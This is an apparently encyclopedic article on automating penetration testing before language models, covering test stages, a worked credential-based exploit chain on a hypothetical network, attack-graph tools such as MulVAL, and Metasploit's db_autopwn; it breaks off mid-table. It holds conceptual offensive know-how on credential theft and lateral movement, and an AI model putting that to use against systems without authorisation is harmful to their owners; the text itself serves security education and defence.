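# Automated exploit chaining and credential discovery in security testing before language models

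## What a penetration test involves and which parts can be automated

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. Testers use "the same tools and techniques as an adversary might", according to *CHECK penetration testing* from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The practice dates from the 1970s, when the US government set up "tiger teams" of specialists to break into early shared computers. The work is still slow and depends on scarce experts, and since the late 1990s researchers and companies have tried to automate parts of it. Some built exploit frameworks such as Metasploit and Core Impact, which store and run ready-made attack code. Others worked on attack graphs, which map the steps an intruder could take in a given network. Since 2023 much of the effort has gone into language-model agents, in which a language model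 repeatedly chooses an action and a surrounding program carries it out and returns the result to the model.

A vulnerability scanner identifies the software on each machine, looks it up in a database of known flaws and reports the matches. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in its *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment*, explains that a scanner checks only for the possible existence of a flaw, whereas a penetration test exploits the flaw to confirm it. NIST also warns that scanners often report flaws that are not there, and that they rate each flaw on its own, although several minor ones can add up to a serious one. According to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Penetration Testing Guidance* (2015), written for firms that handle payment cards, a scan takes seconds to minutes per machine and is due every quarter, while a penetration test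 takes days or weeks and is due once a year.

A system's owner must authorise a test before it starts. In payment-card testing, this is done through written rules of engagement, where the owner and tester agree on the testing hours and how far the tester may exploit a flaw. NIST advises owners to list the machines that testers must leave alone, such as a payroll database too important to risk. If another company hosts part of the network, it usually has to consent in writing too. The NCSC runs a scheme called CHECK, in which companies it has assured test the systems of British government departments and critical infrastructure.

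In a red-team exercise, testers imitate a real attacker pursuing a particular goal, which also shows whether the defenders notice and respond. The *TIBER-EU Framework* (2025) sets out the European Central Bank's (ECB's) model for such exercises, mainly at financial firms. The red team attacks live systems for at least twelve weeks and tries to reach agreed targets, or "flags". Only a small control team inside the firm knows about the exercise. That team and a test manager from the responsible authority approve the attack plan in advance, and they may grant the red team a "leg-up", such as access to an internal network, if it gets stuck. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required such exercises at designated financial firms since January 2025, according to an ECB supervisory guide (2025). The legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2025) gives the minimum frequency as once every three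 years.

Most tests are far smaller. Happe and Cito (2023) interviewed twelve practitioners from roughly Central Europe for *Understanding Hackers' Work*. A typical penetration test took one or two people five to ten days, and a red-team exercise took three or four people thirty days or more.

### The stages of a test

NIST divides a test into planning, discovery, attack and reporting, with a loop from attack back to discovery because access to one machine tends to reveal others. A finer division is more useful for judging what software can do. *Automating Penetration Tests* (Arce and Cáceres, 2001) marks each stage of the work "OK" or "Not OK" according to the tools and practice of the time. Arce and Cáceres worked for a security company and were proposing their own tool, so they had some reason to emphasize the gaps.

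The tester starts with reconnaissance, finding out which machines exist, which network services they offer and which software versions they run. They then look for flaws, mainly by comparing those versions with databases of known vulnerabilities. Arce and Cáceres marked both stages "OK" because plenty of scanners existed and information about flaws was public. NIST observes that people searching by hand can find new or obscure flaws that scanners miss, but much more slowly.

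No tool addressed attack planning, so experienced people had to assemble the scattered findings into a picture of the network before choosing how to attack it.

The tester next tries to gain a foothold, meaning control of one machine from which to go further. This often requires an exploit, which is code or input that uses a flaw to gain something the system should refuse. The 2001 verdict on this step was also Not OK. Public exploits were unreliable, testers had to adapt them and test them in a laboratory, and even testers who knew of a flaw could not always get in through it.

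A foothold may come with few rights. Privilege escalation is the step from those rights to greater ones, for example from the account that runs a web server to the machine's administrator. Credential discovery is the search for anything that proves identity to a system, such as a password, key, token or password hash. A hash is the scrambled form in which a system stores a password, and some systems accept it in place of the password. Testers guess credentials, crack them from hashes, or find them in memory, files and code. Happe and Cito's interviewees searched shared folders for credentials mostly by hand, because the files that matter differ between companies. Copying a whole shared folder to search later takes time and network capacity, and defenders easily detect it.

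In lateral movement, the tester uses a new credential or another exploit to move to another machine or account. Pivoting means using a machine the tester already controls as the starting point for reaching others. Arce and Cáceres thought pivoting might decide whether a test succeeded, yet it was the least formalised part of the job, and setting up tools on each captured machine was monotonous and slow.

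*Beyond Automation* (2026), a survey on the use of language models in penetration testing, lists checking the result as a separate task from exploitation. The tester confirms that the flaw and the break-in are real, then works out what rights they gave, how much of the network they affect and what harm could follow. The last step is cleaning up. The PCI Security Standards Council expects testers to disclose every change they made, so that no test account or leftover tool gives a real attacker a way in. The ECB also requires the deletion or replacement of credentials that the red team compromised. Cleaning up depends on an exact record of what the testers did, for which Arce and Cáceres found only rudimentary tools. Testers often left the customer to restore the machines from backups.

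Much of this division of labour has lasted. In 2015 the PCI Security Standards Council called automation the first logical step in testing a network, since network protocols are standardised, but it did not accept running a tool alone as a test, because a person has to interpret the results. Happe and Cito's interviewees used many small, single-purpose tools and scorned products that promised to do everything. *AutoPentest* (2025) names two tasks that existing tools can automate: listing what is on a network, and exploiting a known flaw that someone has already identified. The second was rated "Not OK" in 2001, and exploit frameworks account for much of the change. Even so, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) places both scanners and scripted exploits low on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5, because they follow predefined patterns.

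### An example network

Exploiting known flaws is only part of the work. For example, in a hypothetical network of four machines, only the web server is reachable from the internet, but an attacker who breaks into it can connect to the other three.

| Machine | Known exploitable flaw | What opens it | What an attacker finds there |
|---|---|---|---|
| W, web server | Yes | An exploit, from the internet | A password for F, in a script |
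| F, file server | None | The password from W | The local administrator password, which also works on A |
| A, administrator's workstation | None | The local administrator password from F | The credentials of a logged-in network administrator |
| D, directory server (the goal) | None | The administrator's credentials from A | Control of accounts across the network |

Suppose first that the tester has every published exploit and ignores credentials. The exploit for W works, which puts F, A and D within reach. Those three are fully patched, so the attack ends with one machine out of four. A vulnerability scanner would give a similar result, with one serious finding on W and three machines that look clean.

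The tester can now read the files on W. One is a script that copies data to F and contains the password it uses, so the tester logs in to F with that password. The script's account has administrator rights on F, which allow the tester to extract the credential of the local administrator, the built-in account that controls that one machine. A has the same local administrator password, so the tester gets into A as well. An administrator of the whole network is logged in on A, and the tester takes that person's credentials from A's memory and uses them to log in to D. This is an exploit chain, a sequence of attack steps in which each makes the next possible, although only the first of these four steps uses an exploit. Patching W would block this attacker but would leave the other three steps open to anyone who got onto W in another way.

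Testers of internal networks often start with only network access, according to Happe and Cito's interviewees. They look through open shared folders for user or administrator credentials and use each account they gain to reach more machines, until they hold the account of an administrator for the entire network. Two interviewees said they often found credentials for such an account in the first phase, without needing the whole sequence.

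### The decisions a program has to make

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Modeling Framework for Automated Penetration Testing*, separate carrying out attack steps from choosing the target, path and method. Carrying out the steps is easier to automate. Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *PentestEval*, divide the work more finely into collecting information, gathering possible weaknesses, filtering them, choosing which to attack next, writing the exploit, and revising it based on the response. They use fixed rules for the first task and treat the other five as work that has traditionally required human expertise. Their scheme covers external attacks, mainly on web applications, and includes little about what a tester must keep track of inside a network. Together with the practitioners' accounts, these papers point to six main decisions. Some may be made by the tool or model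 itself and others by its harness, the program around it that supplies targets, runs actions, stores results and decides when to stop. A person may also have made some in advance.

1. **Which action fits the target.** A flaw that exists only in Windows is useless against a Linux machine, so Yang and colleagues discard every weakness whose preconditions the target does not meet. For F, A and D this leaves no exploits at all, and a program needs some other kind of action, such as trying a password, to make progress. The action also has to stay within the authorised scope.

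2. **In what order to act.** Yang and colleagues write this choice as *wᵢ = f(S, wᵢ₋₁, rᵢ₋₁)*. The next weakness to attack, *wᵢ*, depends on the set *S* of weaknesses that survived the filter, on the weakness just attacked, and on the system's response *rᵢ₋₁*. Human testers weigh other things too. Happe and Cito's interviewees often worked from quiet actions to loud ones, and they considered many automated attacks too noticeable or too unstable for the early phases.

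3. **How to read the output.** An error message after a malformed request may point to a flaw, to a filter doing its job, or to a harmless bug. A tester who expects a refusal may instead receive data, and be unable to tell whether the account in use was entitled to it. Each reading leads to a different next step.

4. **What to remember.** The formula above looks back only one step. If a tester finds the password on W and then spends an hour on dead ends, the password is no longer in the latest response, so something has to store it, preferably with a note of which machine it belongs to. Red teams keep a map of the elements they have discovered or breached and compare it with their idea of where the goal lies. The clean-up needs a record as well.

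5. **Whether a step worked.** An exploit may fail because the flaw is absent or because the exploit contains a mistake, and only in the second case is it worth revising. Success can also be partial: NIST notes that many exploits yield less than full access, or merely teach the tester something about the network. A login to F that gave no administrator rights would be a success of this limited kind, and the chain would stall there.

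6. **When to stop.** The PCI Security Standards Council wants the parties to agree beforehand on what completes a test, and "no compromise of the target systems" is among the outcomes it allows. Yang and colleagues continue until a break-in succeeds or every candidate exploit has repeatedly failed, and they may return to the search for weaknesses when an action reveals something new. Happe and Cito's interviewees, if they obtained the top credentials early, noted the fact and kept attacking until the agreed time ran out. A tester may also have to stop short of an action that would cause damage. On the example network, a program that stops once it has tried every known exploit on every machine will finish with W in hand and the password for F unread.

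## Attack graphs and a test of their predictions, 1998 to 2015

An attack graph shows the steps an intruder could take, what each step requires and what it yields. Security teams first drew these graphs by hand. *Tools for Generating and Analyzing Attack Graphs* (Sheyner and Wing, 2004) reproduces one that filled a whiteboard from floor to ceiling, drawn by a red team at Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre. A program that draws the graph automates part of attack planning, for which Arce and Cáceres found no tools in 2001. It uses a description of the network to calculate how far an attacker could get, without breaking into anything, so its output is a prediction and may be wrong.

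### Likely attacks as shortest paths

*A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis*, published in 1998 by Phillips and Swiler of Sandia, described how a program could build an attack graph from three inputs. A library of attack templates holds the generic steps of known attacks and the conditions each requires, such as a particular operating system version. A configuration file describes the network's machines, the links between them, and each machine's software, patches and users. An attacker profile lists what the attacker starts with, such as a toolkit, a level of skill or physical access to a building.

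Each node of the graph is a stage of the attack, defined by the machines the attacker has reached, the rights gained there and any changes the attacker has made. The program can work backwards from the attacker's goal. It finds templates whose result matches the goal, fills in real machines and users, and adds a node for the conditions that had to hold beforehand. It repeats this for each new node until it reaches conditions the attacker already meets.

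In the paper's example, the attacker's goal is a user account on a machine M. One template covers logging in to M without a password from either A or B, two machines that M trusts. Another covers taking over a machine by sitting down in front of it. The attacker profile includes physical access only to B, so the program combines the templates into a route in which the attacker takes over B in person and then logs in to M from there. It marks the other routes as unreachable.

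Every edge carries a weight, which can be the attacker's cost, the average time a step takes or its probability of success. With costs, the cheapest attack is the path with the smallest sum, and standard shortest-path methods find it quickly, much as a route planner finds the shortest drive. Probabilities need one more step because they multiply. If the steps of a path succeed independently with probabilities *p₁*, *p₂*, …, *pₙ*, the whole path succeeds with probability *p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ*. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

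*ln(p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ) = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ*

No probability exceeds 1, so these logarithms are all zero or negative. Giving each edge the length *−ln pᵢ* makes every length zero or positive, and the most likely path becomes the shortest one. The change of sign matters because nobody knows a fast method for finding the longest path in a general graph.

Suppose that on the example network the exploit for W works with probability 0.8 and each of the three later logins works with probability 0.95. The chain from W through F and A to D then has a length of 0.223 + 3 × 0.051, or about 0.377, and a probability of 0.69. Suppose also that an attack on D directly from W works half the time. That path has only two steps, but its length is 0.223 + 0.693 = 0.916 and its probability is 0.4. The algorithm therefore selects the four-step chain, because its more reliable steps give it a shorter total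 length.

Phillips and Swiler suggested estimating the probabilities by polling experts, counting past attacks and running experiments, but they doubted that the results would be accurate enough to single out one best path. They therefore proposed computing every path within a chosen margin of the best, using a method borrowed from the comparison of biological sequences. A step that appears in many of those paths is a good place to put a defence. Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the steps are independent, which is questionable for credentials. Phillips and Swiler noted that an attacker's chances of getting into two different accounts are strongly correlated. Their paper presented a design more than a finished tool, and they had not yet built a graph of realistic size from even ten or twenty templates.

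### Why the early graphs grew so large

Oleg Sheyner and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University automated the process with a model checker, a program engineers use to look for faults in circuits and communication protocols. The user describes a system and a rule it must never break, and the model checker searches the system's possible states for one that breaks the rule. Their 2002 paper, reprinted in Longstaff and Wing's *Information Assurance Science and Engineering Project* (2004), uses rules such as "the intruder never gains administrator rights on the database machine undetected". An ordinary model checker stops after one violation, but Sheyner's team modified theirs to return all of them, which together form the attack graph. They proved that the graph contains every attack possible in the model and that every part of the graph belongs to such an attack.

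Sheyner's team also used the graph to compare defences. Using arbitrarily chosen detection rates, they calculated that an attacker following the best strategy would take over the database machine undetected with probability 0.2. An extra monitor on the traffic between the two internal machines would have cut this to 0.025, whereas one on the database machine would have cut it only to 0.16.

These results came from a network with two target machines and four kinds of attack, which the tool analyzed in about five seconds. The team then added two machines, four attacks and several new flaws. The tool took two hours to produce the larger graph, which had 5,948 nodes and 68,364 edges. The search took five minutes, and building the graph took the rest. Ou, Boyer and McQueen (2006), in *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation*, ran Sheyner's tool on a network of 10 machines with 5 flaws each.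 It ran for about 15 minutes and produced a graph of 10 million edges.

The graph grows quickly because each node describes the state of the entire network. If an attacker can take *k* unrelated steps in any order, every subset of those steps is a different state, which gives *2ᵏ* states and *k × 2ᵏ⁻¹* edges between them. Three steps produce 8 states and 12 edges, while twenty produce about a million states and more than 10 million edges. Nearly all of these states and edges only record the order in which the attacker took unrelated steps.

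### The monotonicity assumption

Ammann, Wijesekera and Kaushik, in *Scalable, Graph-Based Network Vulnerability Analysis* (2002), made attack graphs much smaller by assuming monotonicity, which means that an attacker never loses a privilege and an exploit stays usable once its conditions hold. The graph therefore doesn't need to record the order of events or every combination of them, only whether the attacker can ever make each fact about the network true. Sheyner's larger model had 229 yes-or-no facts, so the new representation needed at most 229 nodes.

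The algorithm starts with the facts that are initially true. In each round, it applies every exploit whose preconditions are met and labels each new fact with the round number. It stops when a round adds no new facts. Because facts only change from false to true, the number of rounds cannot exceed the number of facts, |A|. Each round takes at most |A| × |E| operations, where |E| is the number of exploits, counted separately for each combination of machines. The total is therefore at most on the order of |A|² × |E|. Most exploits involve an attacking machine and a target, so |E| grows with the square of the number of machines, or with the cube for the few that also need an intermediary.

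This kind of computation is polynomial, so doubling the number of machines multiplies the work by a roughly constant factor, whereas in an exponential computation it squares the work. Under the assumption, finding an attack with no superfluous steps takes little computation, but finding one with the fewest possible steps remains hard.

Ammann and colleagues tried the method on a variant of Sheyner's small network. Eight of the 30 possible exploits mattered, and these combined into three chains. Only one chain escaped detection, the same one Sheyner's team had picked out in their own graph.

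Real attacks sometimes break the assumption. For instance, an exploit may crash the service it attacks, although an intruder who controls the machine can usually restart it. The group spent more than a year encoding exploits from training sessions for penetration testers and found none for which the assumption was implausible. They left out the case where defenders notice the attack and cut off the attacker's access. This simplification is reasonable for finding weaknesses, but less so for a red-team exercise.

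The algorithm became part of a tool for topological vulnerability analysis, which InformIT's *Proactive Intrusion Prevention and Response via Attack Graphs* describes as a complete map of the multistep routes into a network.

### MulVAL's logical rules

Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel (2005) introduced MulVAL, which became one of the best-known attack graph tools. It expresses everything in Datalog, a simple language for logical rules. Facts about the network come from vulnerability scanners, machine settings and firewalls, while the rules describe how attacks work in general. Under one rule, an attacker can run code on a machine if they can connect to a service there that has a remotely exploitable flaw. Under another, an attacker who can run code on a machine can connect to whatever the network allows that machine to reach. Applying these two rules in turn reproduces a chain of exploits with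 pivoting between them. On a real network with hundreds of users, the tool found a violation of the security policy, and the administrators then dealt with it.

The 2006 version by Ou and colleagues outputs a full graph with two main kinds of node, facts and derivations. A fact, such as "the attacker can change files on the file server", requires only one of the derivations leading to it, while a derivation (one application of a rule) requires all of its preconditions. In the paper's example, the attacker takes over a web server and can then change files on the file server either by exploiting a flaw or by using a file share with overly broad permissions. When a workstation later runs one of the altered files, the attacker gains control of the workstation. The file share route requires no software flaw, so the method can also handle configuration mistakes if the input includes the relevant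 facts.

The rule about onward connections has two places for a machine, "from" and "to", and no other rule has more. *N* machines can fill those places in *N²* ways, so the number of derivation steps and the size of the graph are of the order of *N²*. The running time grew somewhat faster because the program had to look up nodes in a growing table. In simulated networks where every machine could connect to every other, Ou and colleagues measured growth between *N²* and *N³*, so a network ten times larger would take between 100 and 1,000 times as long. They reached 1,000 machines on a desktop computer, using nearly all of its 1 GB of memory. Their comparison with Sheyner's tool was not quite fair, since they ran that tool on an older machine with a quarter of the memory, but slower hardware could not explain why its running time grew exponentially while theirs grew polynomially.

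*Evaluating and Strengthening Enterprise Network Security Using Attack Graphs* (Lippmann, Ingols and colleagues, 2005) reports tests of NetSPA, a tool from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, in field trials on networks of up to 3,400 machines and simulations with more than 40,000. The group wanted to automate basic red-team analysis without disturbing the network. Detailed information about flaws was patchy, so they assumed the worst case, that an attacker will exploit any flaw they can reach. They also learned that system administrators would not let them test a tool that required much typing. It was also preferable to run the analysis on a computer off the network, because an intruder could use the attack graph to plan an attack.

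### The example network as a set of rules

By 2006, then, the size of the graph was no longer the main obstacle for this kind of analysis. The quality of the input was another matter, as the example network shows. Two rules, simplified from MulVAL's, cover exploits and pivoting:

1. If the attacker controls machine *x*, and the network lets *x* connect to *y*, the attacker can reach *y*.
2. If the attacker can reach *y*, and *y* has a known exploitable flaw, the attacker controls *y*.

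Under these rules, an attacker who starts from a machine on the internet can compromise W but get no further, just like the tester who had only exploits. A tool using these rules would classify F, A and D as impossible to compromise.

Two more rules deal with credentials:

3. If the attacker controls *x*, and a credential is stored on *x*, the attacker holds that credential.
4. If the attacker holds a credential, can reach *y*, and the credential gives administrator rights on *y*, the attacker controls *y*.

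They change nothing until someone supplies six facts: that W holds a password, that this password gives administrator rights on F, and the same two facts for F and A and for A and D.

| Round | Flaws and connections only | With the six credential facts added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reaches W | Reaches W |
| 2 | Controls W | Controls W |
| 3 | Reaches F, A and D | Reaches F, A and D; holds the password for F |
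| 4 | Nothing new: stops | Controls F |
| 5 | | Holds the local administrator password |
| 6 | | Controls A |
| 7 | | Holds the network administrator's credentials |
| 8 | | Controls D |

A scan for known flaws finds none of these six facts. A tester learns them only after breaking in, so defenders would have to collect them from the inside to make a prediction. One of the facts is also temporary, because the network administrator may log out of A. Under the monotonicity assumption, however, the credentials there count as permanently available.

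### A test against human attackers

For more than a decade, researchers published attack graph methods without checking the predictions against real attempts to break in. Sommestad and Sandström (2015) believed their study, *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, was the first such check. They used a November 2012 exercise on more than a thousand virtual machines, of which 199, in eight fictitious organisations, were monitored targets. Some organisations had only a few computers, while others had several sub-networks with firewalls between them. The machines ran ordinary office and server software, but in older and more vulnerable versions than a typical company would have. Scripts based on the recorded habits of 17 office workers simulated the users, clicking every link and opening every attachment that arrived by email.

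Security researchers from the Swedish Defence Research Agency and specialists from the Swedish Armed Forces attacked the networks as two independent teams. They had 48 hours to find hidden secret keys and used only public tools and publicly known exploits. They logged 134 attempts to break in and gained control of 40 machines, with the highest level of rights on each.

Sommestad and Sandström gave MulVAL the firewall rules, the network layout, the results of Nexpose, a commercial vulnerability scanner, and a list of the machines whose users would fall for a malicious email. MulVAL found 495,360 attack paths from the internet. Sommestad and Sandström then compared the machines on which MulVAL predicted that an attacker could get the highest rights with the machines on which the teams had got them.

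| MulVAL's prediction | Machines | Compromised | Not compromised | Share compromised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 80 | 6 | 74 | 8% |
| Impossible | 119 | 34 | 85 | 29% |

The attackers were more than three times as likely to compromise a machine from the "impossible" group as one from the "possible" group. MulVAL's classification matched the outcome for 91 of the 199 machines, or 46%. Labeling every machine "impossible" would have matched the outcome for 159, or 80%.

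If a team took over an "impossible" machine, the prediction was wrong, but a "possible" machine that nobody took over is weaker evidence of an error, because the teams may have run out of time or missed the opening. On the 74 machines in this second group, the teams mostly guessed passwords, emailed malware and attacked web applications, and they rarely tried the reliable exploits in MulVAL's paths. It is unknown how many of the 74 would have been taken over in another exercise.

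The 34 wrong "impossible" predictions had two causes, which Sommestad and Sandström corrected one at a time. In all 34 cases, the attackers had used a flaw that Nexpose did not report. When the researchers added the missing flaws by hand, MulVAL got 7 of the 34 right. It still classified the other 27 as impossible to control fully, because it assumed that remote exploits gave only an ordinary user's rights and that only exploits run on the machine itself could give administrator rights. These flaws were all known to give full control immediately. After the researchers corrected this too, MulVAL predicted all 40 compromised machines according to the paper's results section, or 39 according to its conclusion.

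A simpler way to catch all 40 was to add the missing flaws and count a machine as compromisable if the attacker could run code on it with any rights. But the tool then also predicted the compromise of the vast majority of machines that the teams had failed to take. Such a list hardly helps an administrator decide what to patch.

Scanners other than Nexpose had similar failures. Holm, Sommestad and colleagues (2011), in *A quantitative evaluation of vulnerability scanning*, had tested seven popular scanners on a network of 28 machines, with and without login credentials. They concluded that scans with credentials were usable but that people had to supplement them, and that results were better for Windows than for Linux. According to Sommestad and Sandström's summary of that work, the scanners detected roughly half of the flaws present. A later Swedish thesis, *Evaluation of two vulnerability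 scanners accuracy and consistency in a cyber range*, compared Nexpose with the scanner OpenVAS and found neither accurate and consistent.

### Objections to the test

Sommestad and Sandström answer six objections, several of them about the attackers. The two teams did not represent every kind of intruder, but they were restricted to public tools, which matched them well with a scanner that looks for publicly known flaws, and a sound prediction should at least correlate with what such people achieve. The teams also chose their targets instead of attacking at random. This could have made MulVAL look worse, since experts rarely try hopeless attacks that any tool would rule out. But it does not explain why the teams succeeded more often where MulVAL had ruled success out, and real attackers also choose their targets. The teams' logs could have contained errors, but screen recordings of half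 the attackers showed only that they had sometimes left out failed attempts.

The networks were unrealistically vulnerable, and some machines had not been updated for a decade. But Sommestad and Sandström argue that old, well-documented flaws should have been easier for the tool to handle.

They partly accept the objection that their test measured the scanner rather than MulVAL. A single Windows flaw from 2008, which Nexpose missed, accounted for 24 of the 40 compromised machines. Yet MulVAL failed on 27 machines even after the scanner's omissions were corrected, and advocates of attack graphs had always relied on scanner output being fed in automatically. The 2011 measurements suggest that switching to Nessus, the scanner MulVAL's developers recommend, would not have made much difference.

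The last objection is that "possible" may mean only "not ruled out", in which case a failed attack proves nothing against the tool. Even on this reading, the tool was wrong about the 34 "impossible" machines that were compromised. A tool built to show everything that might happen would also have assumed that a remote exploit can give full control, which MulVAL did not.

These replies hold up well, but the exact ratio of 29% to 8% is less reliable than it seems. The researchers had built the 199 machines from 88 templates, and the attackers got into the 34 "impossible" machines through only seven different flaws. One flaw that the scanner overlooked, or one labelling rule in MulVAL, could therefore affect dozens of machines at once, so another scanner or a corrected rule might have changed the figures a great deal. How far the result applies to other tools is also uncertain. Sommestad and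 Sandström expect similar tools to share MulVAL's weaknesses, and any tool that relies on a scanner will miss the flaws that the scanner misses. But NetSPA has a separate category for remote exploits that give administrator rights, so it might not have repeated the error behind the 27 misses.

One of the seven flaws was a Windows account with a blank or easily guessed password, not a programming error. The input was missing a fact about credentials, as on the example network, and the tool could not infer it.

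Sommestad and Sandström recommended lower expectations of attack graphs, better scanners, and methods for ranking paths, since nobody can use half a million unranked paths. They also called for more tests of the same kind.

### How attack graphs are used now

Attack graphs mainly help defenders decide what to fix first. The trade publication SC Media lists attack path mapping as a branch of vulnerability management, alongside products that rank flaws by risk. Researchers have extended the graphs from office networks to industrial systems, connected household devices and software containers. The idea has also spread to planning programs that carry out the paths, graphs that use accounts and logins instead of software flaws, and language-model agents that store their findings in a graph.

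Some researchers still prefer graphs of complete network states, despite their size, because they are the most detailed. Li and Hale (2025), in *Attack Graph Generation on HPC Clusters*, built one for a simulated network of 150 computers, a fifth of which had a flaw. The graph had 5.9 million states and 56.6 million edges and took up 13.5 GB. Two computers in a high-performance cluster, with 40 processors each, produced it in a little over two minutes. Merging the two parts of the graph took half of that time. Adding a third and a fourth computer made the process slower, because there were more parts to send and merge.

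## Exploit frameworks and one-command exploitation, 2001 to 2011

An exploit framework carries out the attacks that an attack graph only predicts. Arce and Cáceres argued for such a tool in 2001, and about eight months later their company, Core Security, released Core Impact, which it describes as the first off-the-shelf software for penetration testing. Another company, Immunity, later released Canvas. In October 2003 the security researcher H. D. Moore released a free framework, Metasploit, with 11 exploits.

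### Exploits as interchangeable parts

Moore worked on a penetration testing team whose exploits were still a mess after three attempts to organise them. He recalls in *Metasploit and Money* (2010) that nearly all public exploits had the same few faults. Many contained a fixed memory address that was right for only one version of the target software. Exploit writers rarely recorded how much space the attack code could take up or which characters the target would reject. Adapting the exploits therefore required laboratory work.

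Each exploit in a framework is a module that works the same way as the others and includes information about what it attacks. O'Reilly's *Appendix C. Exploit Framework Modules*, for instance, lists a Metasploit module for a 3Com file-transfer server with the identifier CVE-2005-0277, the flaw's number in CVE, a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Metasploit modules also include a default network port, and later ones include an operating system and a reliability rating. A program can choose an exploit by comparing this information with scan results, without analysing how the exploit works.

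Metasploit also separated the exploit from the payload, the code that runs on the target after the exploit succeeds. Version 2.0, released in April 2004, had 19 exploits and 27 payloads, which would give 19 × 27 = 513 different attacks if every payload worked with every exploit. The real number was lower because a payload has to suit the target's operating system and fit into the space available. Many payloads open a session, a connection through which the tester can run commands on the target. With these payloads, a program can easily test whether an exploit worked by checking whether a session opened.

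The frameworks also kept a shared record of the test. Core Security's *An Argument for an Automated Penetration Testing Framework* describes a single database of machines, operating systems, open ports, discovered user accounts and footholds, along with a log of everything the tester did through the tool. If two scans of the same machine gave different results, the tester could choose between them.

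Core Impact handled pivoting by placing a small program on each machine it captured. The attack modules ran on the tester's computer and sent individual operations to this program to carry out. The same module could therefore work through any captured machine without changes, and the tester could link several of these machines to get deeper into a network. This removed much of the slow set-up work that Arce and Cáceres had complained about.

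Once all this was in place, a short program could automate an attack by reading the record, selecting modules, running them and noting which sessions opened.

### db_autopwn

Moore introduced such a program, called db_autopwn, in September 2006, in an article now available as Rapid7's *Metasploit 3.0 Automated Exploitation*. (Rapid7 is the security company that bought Metasploit in 2009.) The user first filled a database with the results of a scan. The program then compared every exploit with every machine in the database, in one of two ways:

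- **By identifier.** If a vulnerability scanner had reported a set of flaws *V(h)* on machine *h*, and exploit *e* was written for the flaws *R(e)*, the two matched when the sets had at least one identifier in common: *R(e) ∩ V(h) ≠ ∅*.
- **By port.** If *P(h)* was the set of open ports on the machine and *p(e)* was the exploit's default port, the two matched when *p(e) ∈ P(h)*.

It then launched every match.

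Moore considered matching by identifier fairly accurate, but it required a full vulnerability scan and missed any vulnerability the scanner missed. Such omissions had caused errors in MulVAL's results in the Swedish test. Matching by port needed only a quick scan for open ports, so a tester could attack a large group of machines almost at once. But it missed services on unusual ports, and Moore warned of "a fair amount of collateral damage". An open port shows only that some service is listening, so most of the exploits launched at it will be meant for other software, and any of them may crash the service. If each unsuitable exploit independently has a 2% chance of doing so, thirty of them will crash the service with probability 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%.

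Moore's demonstration used a version of Metasploit with 102 exploits against a local network full of vulnerable virtual machines. A scan of 256 addresses found eight running machines, four of which exposed the Windows file-sharing service. The program matched exploits to them by port in about a fifth of a second, then opened five sessions on three of the four. Two sessions were duplicates, on machines where another exploit had also worked. The matches also included modules designed only to crash a machine, which Metasploit disabled by default.

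The program had no separate way to define authorised scope. It treated every machine in the database as a target, and Moore told users not to import anything they weren't allowed to attack.

### The Hail Mary and the removal of db_autopwn

Armitage, a graphical interface for Metasploit, came out in November 2010 with a menu item that launched db_autopwn. Its developer named the item "Hail Mary", after the last-resort pass in American football, because he thought people would use it only as a last resort. Much of a video review the next month was about how badly the feature behaved. In a later article for Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack-simulation product, the developer explained that db_autopwn launched exploits for every operating system at each open service, in no sensible order.

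He replaced it with his own algorithm. For each machine, Armitage looked up the exploits that matched the open services and discarded those below a minimum reliability, then those written for a different operating system. It launched the rest in order of reliability, with the newest first among equally reliable exploits. The filters removed many attacks that could not have worked. The order also matters, because an unreliable exploit may crash a service before a more reliable one runs.

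Armitage's developer still thought little of the Hail Mary feature, which he summed up as "Meh". He called it a loud, blunt instrument with no place in his own way of working. He was prouder of the functions that let a red team work together, and was puzzled that people introducing Armitage kept praising the Hail Mary. He had heard that some users ran it to create noise or to test whether their intrusion detection system would notice.

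Metasploit's developers removed db_autopwn in late 2011. Rapid7 explained that the code "started off as a joke", had never become stable and was more likely to crash than to produce useful results. In *Re: db_autopwn command?*, a reply on the project's mailing list, the maintainer todb (2011) quoted new guidelines for contributors. According to these, such features "rarely did what users expected", and attempts to fix them had led to more and more complicated options. The developers now wanted automation kept outside the framework's core. Some users kept an old copy of Metasploit just for db_autopwn, and a volunteer maintained the command as an add-on.

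Rapid7 recommended several replacements for db_autopwn. The simplest was the resource script, a file of Metasploit commands that run in order and can include code to generate more commands. A remote interface let other software control the framework, and some customers used it to run exploits outside working hours or to test passwords at dozens of sites at once. These methods can do more than db_autopwn because a script can inspect the result of one step before choosing the next, but someone has to anticipate each situation and write a rule for it.

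### A test on a network with few software flaws

Viggiani (2013) tried autopwn on a small virtual network for his master's thesis, *Design and implementation of a non-aggressive automated penetration testing tool*, which he wrote at Truesec, a security company in Stockholm. He attacked three Windows machines from a Linux machine. Autopwn found and launched many matching exploits, but none worked.

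Viggiani had put five weaknesses into the network. One was a software flaw, which the vulnerability scanner Nessus found on all three Windows machines. The others were weak passwords, an administrator account that worked on two machines, a network administrator logged in on an ordinary server, and a shared folder with overly broad permissions. Viggiani's tool found a default database password unaided. It found the other weak password and both account problems only after he gave it a username and a working account.

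This was a single trial on a few machines, and Viggiani used only port matching, so it doesn't show how well matching by identifier would have worked. Moore's better result came from machines he had chosen because they were vulnerable. The two trials suggest that success depended mainly on whether the framework had a working exploit for a flaw in the target.

Viggiani also reports why professional testers avoided such tools. Most tests take place on systems that a company is using, where a crash is unacceptable. Testers at Truesec could usually take full control through basic configuration mistakes, without risky exploits. He adds that a long list of known flaws is less useful to a customer than it seems, because installing updates regularly fixes most of them. A human tester who cracks a password will also try it on other machines, which the automated tools of the time normally did not do.

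### One-command exploitation on the example network

The example network shows the effect of that last limitation. Suppose a tester runs db_autopwn from the internet, where only W is visible, and then again through the foothold on W.

| Run | Matches by identifier | Matches by port | Machines under control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
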